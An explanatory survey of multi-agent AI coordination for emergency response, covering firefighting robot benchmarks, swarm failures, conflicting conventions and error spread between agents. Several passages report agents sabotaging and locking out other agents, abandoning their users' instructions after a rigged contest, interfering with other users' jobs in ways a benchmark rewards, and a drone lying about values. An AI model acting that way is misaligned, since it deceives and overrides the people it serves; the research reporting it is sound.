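GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models gain more from working in teams. *FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models, none of them its maker's most capable, on simulated house fires. When all fire locations were known, using four robots instead of one raised the share of property value saved by 17 to 30 percentage points. With GPT-6 Luna, the share rose from 28% to 58%.

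The gain depended on who made the decisions. One robot controlled by DeepSeek V4 Flash saved 33%. Four robots that decided separately saved 49% if they could exchange messages and 38% if they couldn't. But when one copy of the model directed all four, they saved only 28%, less than the single robot.

Zu and colleagues compared teams with and without messages in four settings of a harder task, where robots also had to find and rescue people. In three of the settings, civilians lost more health when the robots could communicate. One possible reason is that urgent messages interrupted whatever a robot was doing, but the experiment did not test this. The simulator delivered every message, so these results don't show how current models cope with a failing network.

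### Agents and fires that come and go

Real crews run out of water, and new fires start while they work. The MOASEI competition tests agents under such changes. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes a wildfire track in which fires spread, agents drop out when their suppressant runs low, and some fires need several agents at once. Extinguishing a fire that needs k agents earns 2ᵏ points, so a fire that needs three agents is worth eight points. The penalty for a fire that burns out is one point.

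Three teams entered this track. The organisers ran each entry 256 times in each of three scenarios and compared it with simple rules. The last scenario changed the most.

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tehran (image-style neural network) | 5.27 | 6.53 | −0.39 |
| Markov Mayhem (graph neural network) | 5.18 | 6.48 | −0.30 |
| BIT Student (LLM-based) | 3.75 | 3.97 | Crashed |
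| Rule: fight the smallest fire | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 |
| Rule: fight the largest fire | 4.52 | 3.26 | −2.80 |
| Do nothing | −2.54 | −4.20 | −6.00 |

Patino and colleagues credit graph networks with adapting well when agents and tasks change, but the two winning entries did not perform significantly differently from the rule of fighting the smallest fire, which involves no learning. The rule may work partly because agents that apply it to the same fires choose the same target. Choosing the same target sent three ambulances to one patient in the flooded town, but it is useful when a fire needs several agents.

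The language model in the third entry rewrote the agents' strategy between runs and did not direct them during a fire, so the result provides little evidence about LLM agents that make decisions in real time.

The 2026 edition added a bonus wildfire track in which agents' equipment also changes, for example in how much suppressant they can carry. Eight teams registered, but the only final entry was for the ride-sharing track. The competition therefore produced no new results on whether learned methods can beat the simple rule for wildfires.

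### Assigning crews from the centre

Fire agencies assign crews to large wildfires over days, which gives a central planner time to collect reports and compare options. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that makes these assignments, accounting for travel times, compulsory rest and fires that need several crews. It can handle more than 100 crews at once.

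Assigning crews is difficult because sending them to a fire today changes how many it will need tomorrow. The program starts with a few possible schedules for each crew and a few suppression plans for each fire, and finds the best combination. It then calculates the value of a day of crew time at each fire, which is high where another crew would prevent the most damage. Using these values, it searches for new schedules and plans that could improve the combination, and repeats the process until it finds none. The result can include fractions of crews, so further steps convert it to whole crews.

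The researchers estimated how crews affect a fire's growth using 8,336 daily records from American wildfires. Dispatchers send more crews to fires that are already dangerous, so simply comparing fires with many and few crews would be misleading. To account for this, the researchers adjusted statistically for weather, terrain and other recorded differences.

According to Boussioux and colleagues, the optimised assignments can reduce the burned area by twice as much as simple rules based on fire size and distance. If a simple rule saved 10,000 acres compared with sending no crews, the optimised assignments would save about 20,000. This result comes from calculations with the fitted fire model, not from real crews, and simple rules are easier to beat than experienced dispatchers. The researchers also excluded records of fires growing by more than 4,000 acres a day, so the model is least informative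 about the fastest-growing fires.

Language models have a weaker record on staffing. In *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models data on terrain, weather and population. The best of them predicted daily personnel on five California fires more accurately than a physical formula and a small neural network. However, Chen, Li and colleagues did not test the models against the rule of repeating today's number, and none of the six models tested by Zhao and colleagues could beat that rule. Zhao and colleagues also found that two of their models mostly copied the typical staffing change from similar past fires when the prompt included them. Both studies measured how well models predict the number of people agencies sent, which may differ from the number a fire needed.

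A central program suits daily decisions about crews that can be reached by phone. It would be a poor fit for the drones behind the ridge, which have minutes to act and may have no link to headquarters. A sensible arrangement would assign crews to fires centrally and let the agents at each fire divide the local work among themselves.

### Do spare robots make a swarm reliable?

Supporters of swarms often argue that a swarm is robust because it can lose a few members and carry on. Suppose a search needs seven working drones, and each drone has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. With exactly seven drones, the chance that all of them work is 48%. With ten, the chance that at least seven work is 99%.

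This calculation assumes that drones fail independently and that a failed drone does no harm to the others. In 2006 the roboticists Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini examined the second assumption by working through what would happen if each part of a robot failed in a swarm whose robots stay within radio range of one another while moving towards a beacon. A robot that lost all power became an obstacle the others could drive around. A robot whose motors failed while its radio still worked was more dangerous, because its neighbours still treated it as a member of the group and stayed close to it. One such robot could hold the swarm in place.

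The same could happen in an auction. If drone B's motor jams but its radio still works, it may keep bidding for survivors it cannot reach. If B stops transmitting instead, the others can cancel its bids after a time limit.

Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Winfield later combined a reliability model with robot trials in which they deliberately caused failures. They found that, for the worst kind of partial failure, the reliability of the whole swarm fell quickly as the number of robots grew. Larger swarms contain more robots that can fail in this way. If each robot has a 1% chance of failing this way during a mission, the chance that at least one will is about 10% with ten robots and 63% with 100.

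A swarm can free itself if enough working robots keep moving towards the beacon, but a larger swarm takes longer, and another robot may fail in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking free takes one minute per robot in the swarm, and that each robot fails on average once in 100 hours. Ten robots then need ten minutes, with about a 2% chance of another failure before they are free. A hundred robots need 100 minutes, and the chance is about 80%. In this way, adding robots can make a swarm less reliable.

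This finding applies most directly to robots that must move together, such as a chain of drones relaying messages into a valley. Drones that search separate areas have no reason to stay close to a broken one, so if one drone's motor jams, its area goes unsearched but the others keep searching.

Fault detection offers a more general solution. In 2009 Anders Christensen, Rehan O'Grady and Marco Dorigo had robots flash their lights in unison and treat any robot that stopped flashing as failed. This works well for a dead robot, but one with jammed wheels can keep flashing unless it detects its own fault and stops deliberately. Similarly, a drone could compare its movement with its motor commands and withdraw its bids if it isn't moving. That would turn a dangerous partial failure into a simpler one that the group can work around.

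Robots can also sometimes repair one another. Jon Timmis, Bjerknes, Winfield and another colleague borrowed an idea from the immune system, in which cells surround an infection to contain it. In their 2016 design, when a robot has too little power to move, working robots gather around it and share their energy. This won't fix a broken wheel, and the helpers have to leave their own work.

Fault detectors make mistakes too. If a check wrongly flags 1% of healthy robots, a swarm of 100 loses about one working robot per check. Requiring three failed checks in a row would nearly eliminate these losses if the errors were independent, but a drone holding still against a strong wind could fail all three for the same reason. The extra checks also give a stuck robot more time to hold back the others.

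## Incompatible conventions and conflicting instructions

A group of agents can fail even when each one works as its makers intended. Agents with the same goal may follow incompatible rules, and agents with different principals may have instructions that are impossible to carry out together.

### Two good rules that fail together

Suppose two driverless cars from different companies are waiting one behind the other on a narrow one-way street when an ambulance comes up behind them. The ambulance can pass if both cars pull over to the same side, but not if they pull over to opposite sides. Both companies want it to get through, so a single score describes the outcome for both.

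| | Car B pulls left | Car B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| Car A pulls left | 1 | 0 |
| Car A pulls right | 0 | 1 |

Company A programs its cars to pull left, and company B programs its cars to pull right. Each company tests only with its own cars and scores 1 every time. When a car from A meets a car from B on a shared street, they score 0. Two cars that picked a side at random would do better, because they would clear the way half the time.

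*ConventionPlay* (2026) formally defines two conventions as incompatible if agents that follow different ones score lower together, by at least a set margin, than either kind scores with its own. Two conventions can score identically in their makers' tests and still be incompatible, so more testing within one fleet would not reveal the problem.

A small minority of cars that follow a different convention can often prevent coordination. If 90% of cars pull right, 10% pull left, and five random cars are queuing in front of the ambulance, the chance that all five choose the same side is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%.

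Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. A vision model described each traffic scene in words, and the copies chose how to respond. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so these numbers are out of date. The cause of the failures may still affect newer models, because each model was following the rule it had learned. A far better driver trained on American rules would also pull right, unless it realised that the car ahead had learned a different rule.

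### How newer models cope with strangers

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses small games to test whether newer models take this into account. In one, a player called Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. The players cannot agree on a code beforehand. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself.

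Suppose Bob always guesses, and he uses the same code as Alice with probability p. Using the light then earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average. Removing the wall always earns 5, so the light is better only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob uses the same code.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned a light on to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 took the lit light to mean a dog. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, then picked one. Models that wrote programs for the game often relied on alphabetical order, which is no safer, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games.

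The newest models can coordinate much better if they have time to prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models had up to two hours to write and test a program that would play with unfamiliar partners. On one kitchen layout in a two-player cooking game, agents trained the usual way, by playing with copies of themselves, averaged 154 points with their own partners but −55 with partners from a separate training run. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 and 137 respectively. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

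The instructions mattered as much as the model. When the researchers asked for the highest score with the program's own partner, the more capable models wrote programs that lost more points with unfamiliar partners. A capable model can evidently write programs that work well with unfamiliar partners or programs that don't, so developers have to ask for compatibility and test for it. Chirra and colleagues warn that success in games is not evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

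Running the same model in every car might make coordination simpler, but copies don't always agree. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model chose the same option without communicating, in a game where they had to match. They earned 3 and 2 points, compared with an average of 1.2 each at the equilibrium where both players randomise. However, when Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%. In the other games, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn anything from the light.

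### When agents build one thing together

Agents on a long project can produce conflicting work even when they have time to talk. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. The agents had a discussion forum and a shared code repository, and each change an agent proposed had to be merged with everyone else's work.

With 80 agents, swarms running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to their games, respectively. Most were never merged, often because they conflicted with one another and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents shared files. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate shows only that the agents avoided conflicting changes.

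Like the sectors in RoboCup Rescue, separate files prevent collisions, but they don't help with a job that needs two agents at once.

Some arithmetic shows why extra agents help so little when their work overlaps. Suppose each agent proposes one change, any two changes have a 2% chance of conflicting, and a conflict ruins both. With n agents, the expected number of usable changes is

n × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

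This gives about 8 usable changes with 10 agents, 19 with 50 and 16 with 80, so adding the last 30 agents makes the result worse. Real agents can repair some conflicts, but that takes time too. Adding agents also doesn't speed up steps that must follow one another, such as clearing a road before an ambulance can use it. If such steps make up a quarter of a job, no number of agents can finish it more than four times as fast as one agent.

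More agents are useful when the parts of a job are independent. Anthropic also had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, where missing one flaw doesn't spoil the search for another. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much text. Half of the 266 were in places the separate agents had not been told to look, and where both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports the same pattern across 180 set-ups, where coordination helped on parallel tasks and hurt on sequential ones.

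Even current models can gain little from working in teams. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on programming tasks, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

The game builders at least had one goal. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model tasks that could not all succeed. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted them by how the dispute ended:

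- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed on a resolution
- not at all

With every model, agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other's work. Most disputes between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% ended in a truce, though in some cases only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout.

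A truce may not be what the people instructing the agents wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a speed contest between the three versions. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. In many other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in, which is better when only a person can decide which instruction should take priority.

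### Separate agents compared with one shared agent

Openly contradictory orders are probably rarer than requests that compete for the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied competing requests in four simulated workplaces. In each, it compared one agent serving all the users with a team in which every user had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message one another.

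| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes merged by the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

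The fourth workplace was a group food order or travel booking in which one user had a special request, sometimes for a medical reason. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did. The researchers turned the three workplaces other than the software queue into a 74-scenario benchmark called MAMUBench.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Other agents interfered too much. Those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so a benchmark that measured only the total would reward it.

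In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but failed to act on it. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5 agents missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. Many of these agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

The group orders failed mainly because of timing. In 94–99% of completed orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47–67% of cases, the request had reached that agent's working text before the order went out. Agents that had received it there by then honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those that had not.

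*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes similar problems in more than 2,500 runs with agents acting for different organisations. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that agents often ignored a directory of available partners unless their task specified who had the missing document. Lead agents also often submitted their work before replies arrived, more so in larger teams.

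### Four agencies at one accident

None of these experiments involved emergency services, so what follows is inference. Suppose a storm drops a power line onto a car on a road to a hospital. The fire service's agent is trying to keep the line dead while a crew frees the driver. The utility's agent is trying to restore power to the hospital, the police agent is trying to close the road, and the road agency's agent is trying to keep it open for ambulances. Each aim is reasonable, but the agents cannot achieve all four at once.

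The utility's agent could act before reading the fire crew's message, as the agents in the group orders did, and switch the line back on while people are touching the car. If the police agent sees the road repeatedly reopen, it may treat the road agency's agent as a malfunction and block its access. The fire agent may never ask whether a second line feeds the same pole if its instructions mention only the driver. The auctions that rescue robots use to divide tasks would not settle this, because they need a common scale of value and the agencies disagree about priorities.

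Real agencies have advantages that the simulated users lacked. They share the goal of saving lives, train together, and have people monitoring what their software does. But a mistake involving a live wire can kill someone, whereas a mistaken food order can be placed again.

### Agreed protocols

Agents can develop conventions through repeated contact, but two cars that meet once in front of an ambulance cannot, so someone has to supply the rule. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the others can follow, since nobody gains by lying. The ambulance could broadcast "pull right". *LangCoop* (2025) describes simulated cars that adjust to one another's stated intentions, and suggests that such messages could also be used for emergency-vehicle alerts. A fixed code for left or right would be harder to misread than a free-form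 sentence.

The best measurement of how much a written convention helps comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another limited hints. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 with a bot that follows hint conventions popular with human players. The pairs averaged 14.9 points when the model had no description of the conventions and 20.3 when it had one. Two copies of the bot average 21.1.

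Hayler and colleagues gave agents short written advice to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. Failures became less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. But the advice also made agents too cautious, so they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played. In traffic, a car's safe option is often to stop, which can block an ambulance behind it.

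Agencies should also write their conventions down for the people on the scene. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of language models developed shared descriptions over repeated rounds, but mixed pairs did not. A crew and its drones may therefore not develop a common shorthand through practice alone.

### One commander

Emergency services usually put one incident commander in charge of a scene. The experiments support this practice only in some conditions. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to teams sharing a computing budget, teams of every size did better. Teams of four and eight whose lead was told to rank jobs by value beat the single shared agent, even when the lead could only give advice. This is encouraging for agencies that have no legal power over one another.

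Appointing a lead made almost no difference when the researchers reran failed Opus 5 group orders. When only the lead could check out, 47% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% when the orders were just tried again. A lead can decide what matters most, but it can also miss a message. In Anthropic's game-building swarms, appointing one agent as chief executive changed little, and in the simulated house fires, one model directing four robots did worse than a single robot. A lead therefore seems to help when nobody is setting priorities, and to help much less when it is overloaded or badly informed.

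Giving all the agencies one shared agent would be the most centralised arrangement. That agent would need access to police records and control of the power grid, and it would have to judge whose instructions take priority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current systems are built to satisfy one dominant user.

### Explicit priorities and enforced checks

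Telling agents the priorities may provide much of the benefit of having a commander. In the software queue, teams merged the more valuable of two changes first in only 19–49% of pairs. When a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priority order and the lead had dropped the least important change, they achieved 97% of the best possible value, more than the shared agent did. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. The 97% comes from only five runs per scenario, but the gain is plausible because the agents no longer had to guess which changes mattered most.

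In the clinic, adding a few standing instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The most important was not to send an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day visit. The shared agent scored 84.3% without these additions, so its result might have risen too. The researchers wrote the added instructions after seeing how the teams failed. An agency can do the same after a drill, but its first real flood may cause a failure that its instructions don't cover.

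Rules enforced by software worked better for the group orders than written rules. Written rules against overriding others and ordering too early helped somewhat, but agents kept overriding requests. When the system refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 orders succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% for a retry alone.

At the accident, a similar check could stop the utility's agent from restoring power while a message from the fire crew is unread. Limiting agents' permissions would also help. The agents in the language dispute could lock one another out only because they had full control of the shared machine, and a police agent doesn't need to be able to disable the road agency's account.

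The check would fail if the fire crew's radio went down before the crew sent its warning, because there would be no unread message to block the switch. A safer design keeps the line dead until the crew confirms that it is clear. But a broken radio might then leave the hospital without power, so someone at the utility needs the authority to override the lock and a way to find out whether anyone is still at the car.

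## How errors and false reports spread between agents

A fire crew can be in danger if a utility's agent misses the crew's message, or if every agent accepts a wrong message. How far an error spreads depends on how many agents handle it and how often they catch it.

### A flood report passed down a chain

Suppose a drone reports that a street is flooded. A planner adds the street to a list of hazards, a dispatcher uses the list to choose ambulances, and a route service sends them around the water. If each of the four agents does its part correctly 95% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the ambulances get the right route about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

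Each agent may also need to complete several steps, such as reading a map, converting coordinates and filling in a form. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time therefore succeeds about 36% of the time. For that chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

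The formula is too pessimistic if some mistakes are harmless or if later agents notice them. For example, a dispatcher might notice that a street reported as flooded is at the top of a hill. The formula also doesn't show which step went wrong, which operators need to know to repair the workflow.

### A false report in a network

Suppose the drone mistakes a wet street for a flooded one and sends its report to the planner, the dispatcher and the route service at the same time. Each agent that accepts the report passes it to three more. In general, a misled agent misleads kq others on average if it sends the wrong message to k agents and each accepts it with probability q.

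With k = 3 and q = 0.2, that average is 0.6, and the error dies out after misleading 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents on average, counting the drone. With q = 0.5, the average is 1.5, so on average about eight agents are newly misled in the fifth round and 58 in the tenth. The error still has a 24% chance of dying out, because the first few recipients may reject it.

Adding contacts can push a group past the threshold of kq = 1 even if no agent becomes more likely to accept a wrong message. If each agent accepts 30% of wrong messages, kq is 0.9 with three contacts per agent and 1.2 with four. An engineer who gives each agent a fourth contact to make the group better informed could therefore also let false reports spread.

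The model assumes that each message reaches new agents. In a small group, the same report soon comes back to agents that already have it. This limits how many agents the report can mislead, but can also make it look better supported than it is. Suppose one street in ten is flooded, and a drone is nine times as likely to report a flood on a flooded street as on a dry one. After one report, the chance of a flood is 50%. A second, equally reliable and independent report raises it to 90%. If a dispatcher only repeats the drone's report, the chance is still 50%, but a planner that counts the dispatcher as a second observer will act as if it were 90%. Each message should therefore name the original observer.

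### How much do teams amplify errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents only 4.4 times, and other researchers have begun to cite these figures. In the paper, Kim and colleagues studied 180 set-ups, comparing single agents with small teams on tasks such as web research, financial analysis and office work. In the independent teams, three agents worked separately before a final step combined their answers. In the centralised teams, a lead agent divided the work among three others and checked their results.

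The first version of the paper, from December 2025, defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The two amplification figures cannot be that ratio. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so the highest possible ratio, for a team that failed every time, is about 1.9. The published success rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams 1.01 times as often.

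The 2026 revision, which covers 260 set-ups, separates the two measures. It describes 17.2 and 4.4 as "trace-level" figures, estimated from the text that agents produced as they worked. They are meant to capture how errors multiply during the work, so 17.2 doesn't mean that a team's final answer is 17 times as likely to be wrong.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) supports this reading. It shows that if an uncaught error in any of n independent subtasks makes a job fail, the job fails at most n times as often as a single subtask, so a team of three could not reach 17.2. The theorem also applies to teams with a checker. If four agents each make an error 5% of the time, the job fails 18.5% of the time. Adding a central agent that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to 4.9%, about the same as one agent on one subtask.

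In the revised analysis, trace-level amplification had no significant overall relationship with performance. In the first version, it had hurt performance most on tasks with many software tools, but this effect disappeared in the revision.

Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors, which are easier to interpret. Errors were 22.7% less common in teams whose members or leader checked the work than with a single agent, and 4.6% more common in independent teams. The clearest gain was in remembering facts established earlier in the task, which centralised teams overlooked 8.3% of the time and independent teams 24.1%. Checking seems to reduce errors, but by much less than the widely quoted figures suggest.

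### What gets lost in a handoff

A report can become wrong without any agent making an obvious mistake. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026) tested this with a chain of three LLM agents. The first interpreted a technical report on a product, the second turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and the third polished the draft. Only the first agent saw the original report.

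GPT-5 then scored each advertisement against the report from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). A score of 4 to 6 means that the advertisement leaves out an important limit, for instance by calling a device that is waterproof in a pool "beach-ready". Higher scores mean serious inaccuracies. The average scores for five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3.

The handoffs may account for only part of the drift, because advertisements tend to exaggerate anyway and no single agent wrote an advertisement from the full report for comparison. But the flood report could plausibly lose its limits in the same way. "Water on 40 metres of the northbound lane at 14:10" could reach the route service as "street closed", and ambulances would then avoid a southbound lane that is still open. A form with separate fields for place, lane, time and source would make such details harder to drop.

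Working in a chain can also stop an agent from asking questions. GPT-4o asked what the user meant when it received an ambiguous request directly, but as the first agent in a team it did not ask in any of four test scenarios. In one, it picked one of the many towns called Springfield. A dispatch agent that guessed between two Mill Roads could send an ambulance to the wrong one. Testing the model on its own would have missed this problem, though newer models may ask more readily.

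### Majorities and authorities

The same study tested whether agents give in to a majority. In one experiment, a false news story had far more prominent coverage than its correction. Seven agents gathered news quickly from popular outlets, and three checked specialist sources. In six of ten runs, the agent that summarised the discussion concluded that the story was true.

The researchers suggest that the summarising agent followed the majority, but their counts fit this explanation poorly. In four of the six wrong runs, the agents judged the story fake more often than true. The prominence of the sources may have mattered more than the number of agents.

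A second experiment gives better evidence of conformity. Agents debated how to fix a phone that overheated. Analysts who had read customer complaints wanted to slow the processor, while engineers who had found a software bug wanted to repair it. With seven analysts and three engineers, the moderator chose the wrong remedy in six of eight runs. With three analysts and seven engineers, it chose the wrong remedy in one of eight. In four of the six failures, the moderator's instructions had initially favoured the right remedy.

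Rank had an even stronger effect. In a chain of agents planning a medical treatment, one agent recommended the right plan, and then a "senior clinician" recommended the wrong one. The next agent checked for dangerous errors, and the last wrote the final plan. When these two agents knew nothing about the clinician's rank, all ten runs ended with the right plan. When their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, though possibly wrong, all ten runs ended with the wrong plan. In an emergency, an agent that checks a commander's order may therefore work better if it doesn't know who gave the order.

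Some false reports are deliberate. In another of the study's simulations, one drone told a second drone how valuable each search target was. The first drone was instructed to put the team's score ahead of its own, yet it misreported values in all eight runs, and 56% of them on average. Drones from one fire department have no incentive to mislead each other, but vehicles from rival companies that share road reports might.

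These experiments used small numbers of runs, so the percentages are rough.

### The lying scout and the lone witness

Two experiments by Anthropic show why making agents more sceptical, to stop them accepting bad reports too easily, can backfire.

In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent's instructions did not mention that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

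The second experiment used groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but only one agent knew each fact that favoured the right one. To succeed, an agent had to realise that its private information mattered, and the others had to accept it. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

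Agents that are sceptical of lone reports contradicting the majority act on fewer false reports but ignore more true ones. Suppose they receive 100 such reports, half of them false. If they accept 80% regardless of content, they act on 40 false reports and ignore 10 true ones. If they accept only 20%, they act on 10 false reports and ignore 40 true ones, so they make 50 mistakes either way.

When reports conflict, agents need to know what each observer could see and when. Counting votes is not enough, because a lone dissenting report may be an error or may describe something the other observers couldn't see. Suppose three drones report that a street is clear and a fourth reports a flood. If all four photographed the same stretch within a minute, the fourth probably has a faulty camera. If only the fourth flew over the street's underpass, the other three reports don't cover it, and the planner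 should act on the flood report.

Anthropic points out that human institutions already make such distinctions. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Emergency agents could keep a record of how often each source has been right, but a drone on its first mission would have no record, and a source with a good record could still send false reports if its camera had just broken.

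### When power and communications fail together

Failures can also spread between the services that agents rely on. Phone masts and traffic lights need electricity, power stations need communications for their control signals, and repair crews need passable roads. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (2018) cites the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina as a catastrophic example of such dependence. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) reports that in Italy on 28 September 2003, the loss of power stations disabled communication servers, which shut down more power stations and led to a nationwide blackout.

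In 2010 the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this kind of cascade. As *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) explains, each power station in the model is paired with one communication node, and if either fails, so does the other. A station or node also fails when it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. When a storm destroys some power stations, the communication nodes paired with them fail, which cuts off other communication nodes. The stations paired with those nodes then fail too, and failures keep spreading between the two networks until no more occur.

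Let p be the share of power stations that survive the storm and S the share still working when the cascade ends. In large random networks with four links per node on average, a node has no link to the working part of its network with probability e^(−4S). A station keeps working only if it survives the storm and both it and its partner stay connected, so

S = p(1 − e^(−4S))²

If 62% of the stations survive the storm, 37% are still working at the end, but if 61% survive, none are. A power network that didn't depend on communications would follow the same formula without the square, and the share still working at the end would fall only from 55% to 54%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this sudden collapse as the main difference between linked networks and isolated ones.

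Later research found that the model leaves out important features of real power grids. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) argue in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* that any realistic account has to calculate how electricity flows. For example, if three lines that can each carry 80 megawatts share a load of 180 and one fails, the other two have to carry 90 each. They then fail too, even though both were still connected to the network.

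Communications can also help in the same example. If a control centre learns of the first failure in time and cuts demand by 20 megawatts, the two remaining lines carry 80 megawatts each and keep working. Parandehgheibi and colleagues designed a similar control policy. It first identifies the unavoidable failures, then redistributes power so that the remaining communication nodes have enough and no line is overloaded.

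*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) reaches the opposite conclusion from Buldyrev's model for most conditions. Closer links between power and communications reduce the risk if a power station can keep running without its control signal, but increase it if losing the signal shuts the station down. The risk therefore depends mostly on what each part does when it loses contact. A traffic light that switches to a fixed schedule when its network connection fails, instead of going dark, keeps the damage from spreading to the street.

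### What checks, redundancy and isolation cost

In the flood example, suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of mistakes, and someone can correct whatever it catches. Checking after each of the four agents raises the chance of a correct route from 81% to 96% but adds two minutes. Checking only the final route against the drone's photograph also gives 96% and adds just 30 seconds. This works only if the agents pass the photograph along with the report, because the route alone doesn't show whether the street is under water.

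Even a short delay in closing a flooded street matters. If ten cars a minute are heading for the water, a two-minute check of the report lets 20 more reach it. It makes sense to close the street on the first report and check afterwards, but to check before reopening it, because a needless closure usually only forces drivers to take a detour. In an evacuation, closing first may be the worse choice, since a false report could close the only road out.

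Checking also slows language-model teams. In the study by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams averaged 27.7 rounds of reasoning, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and succeeded about equally often. A dispatcher with seconds to act may do better with one agent and a simple automatic check, such as whether the reported street exists and is near the drone.

Redundancy means asking for a second observation. Suppose a drone reports a flood on 5% of dry streets and 90% of flooded ones. If two drones must agree, false alarms fall to 0.25%, but the pair detects only 81% of real floods. With a majority vote among three drones, the false alarm rate is about 0.7% and detection rises to 97%. The vote has to wait for a second matching report, and fog or a shared software fault could still mislead all three drones.

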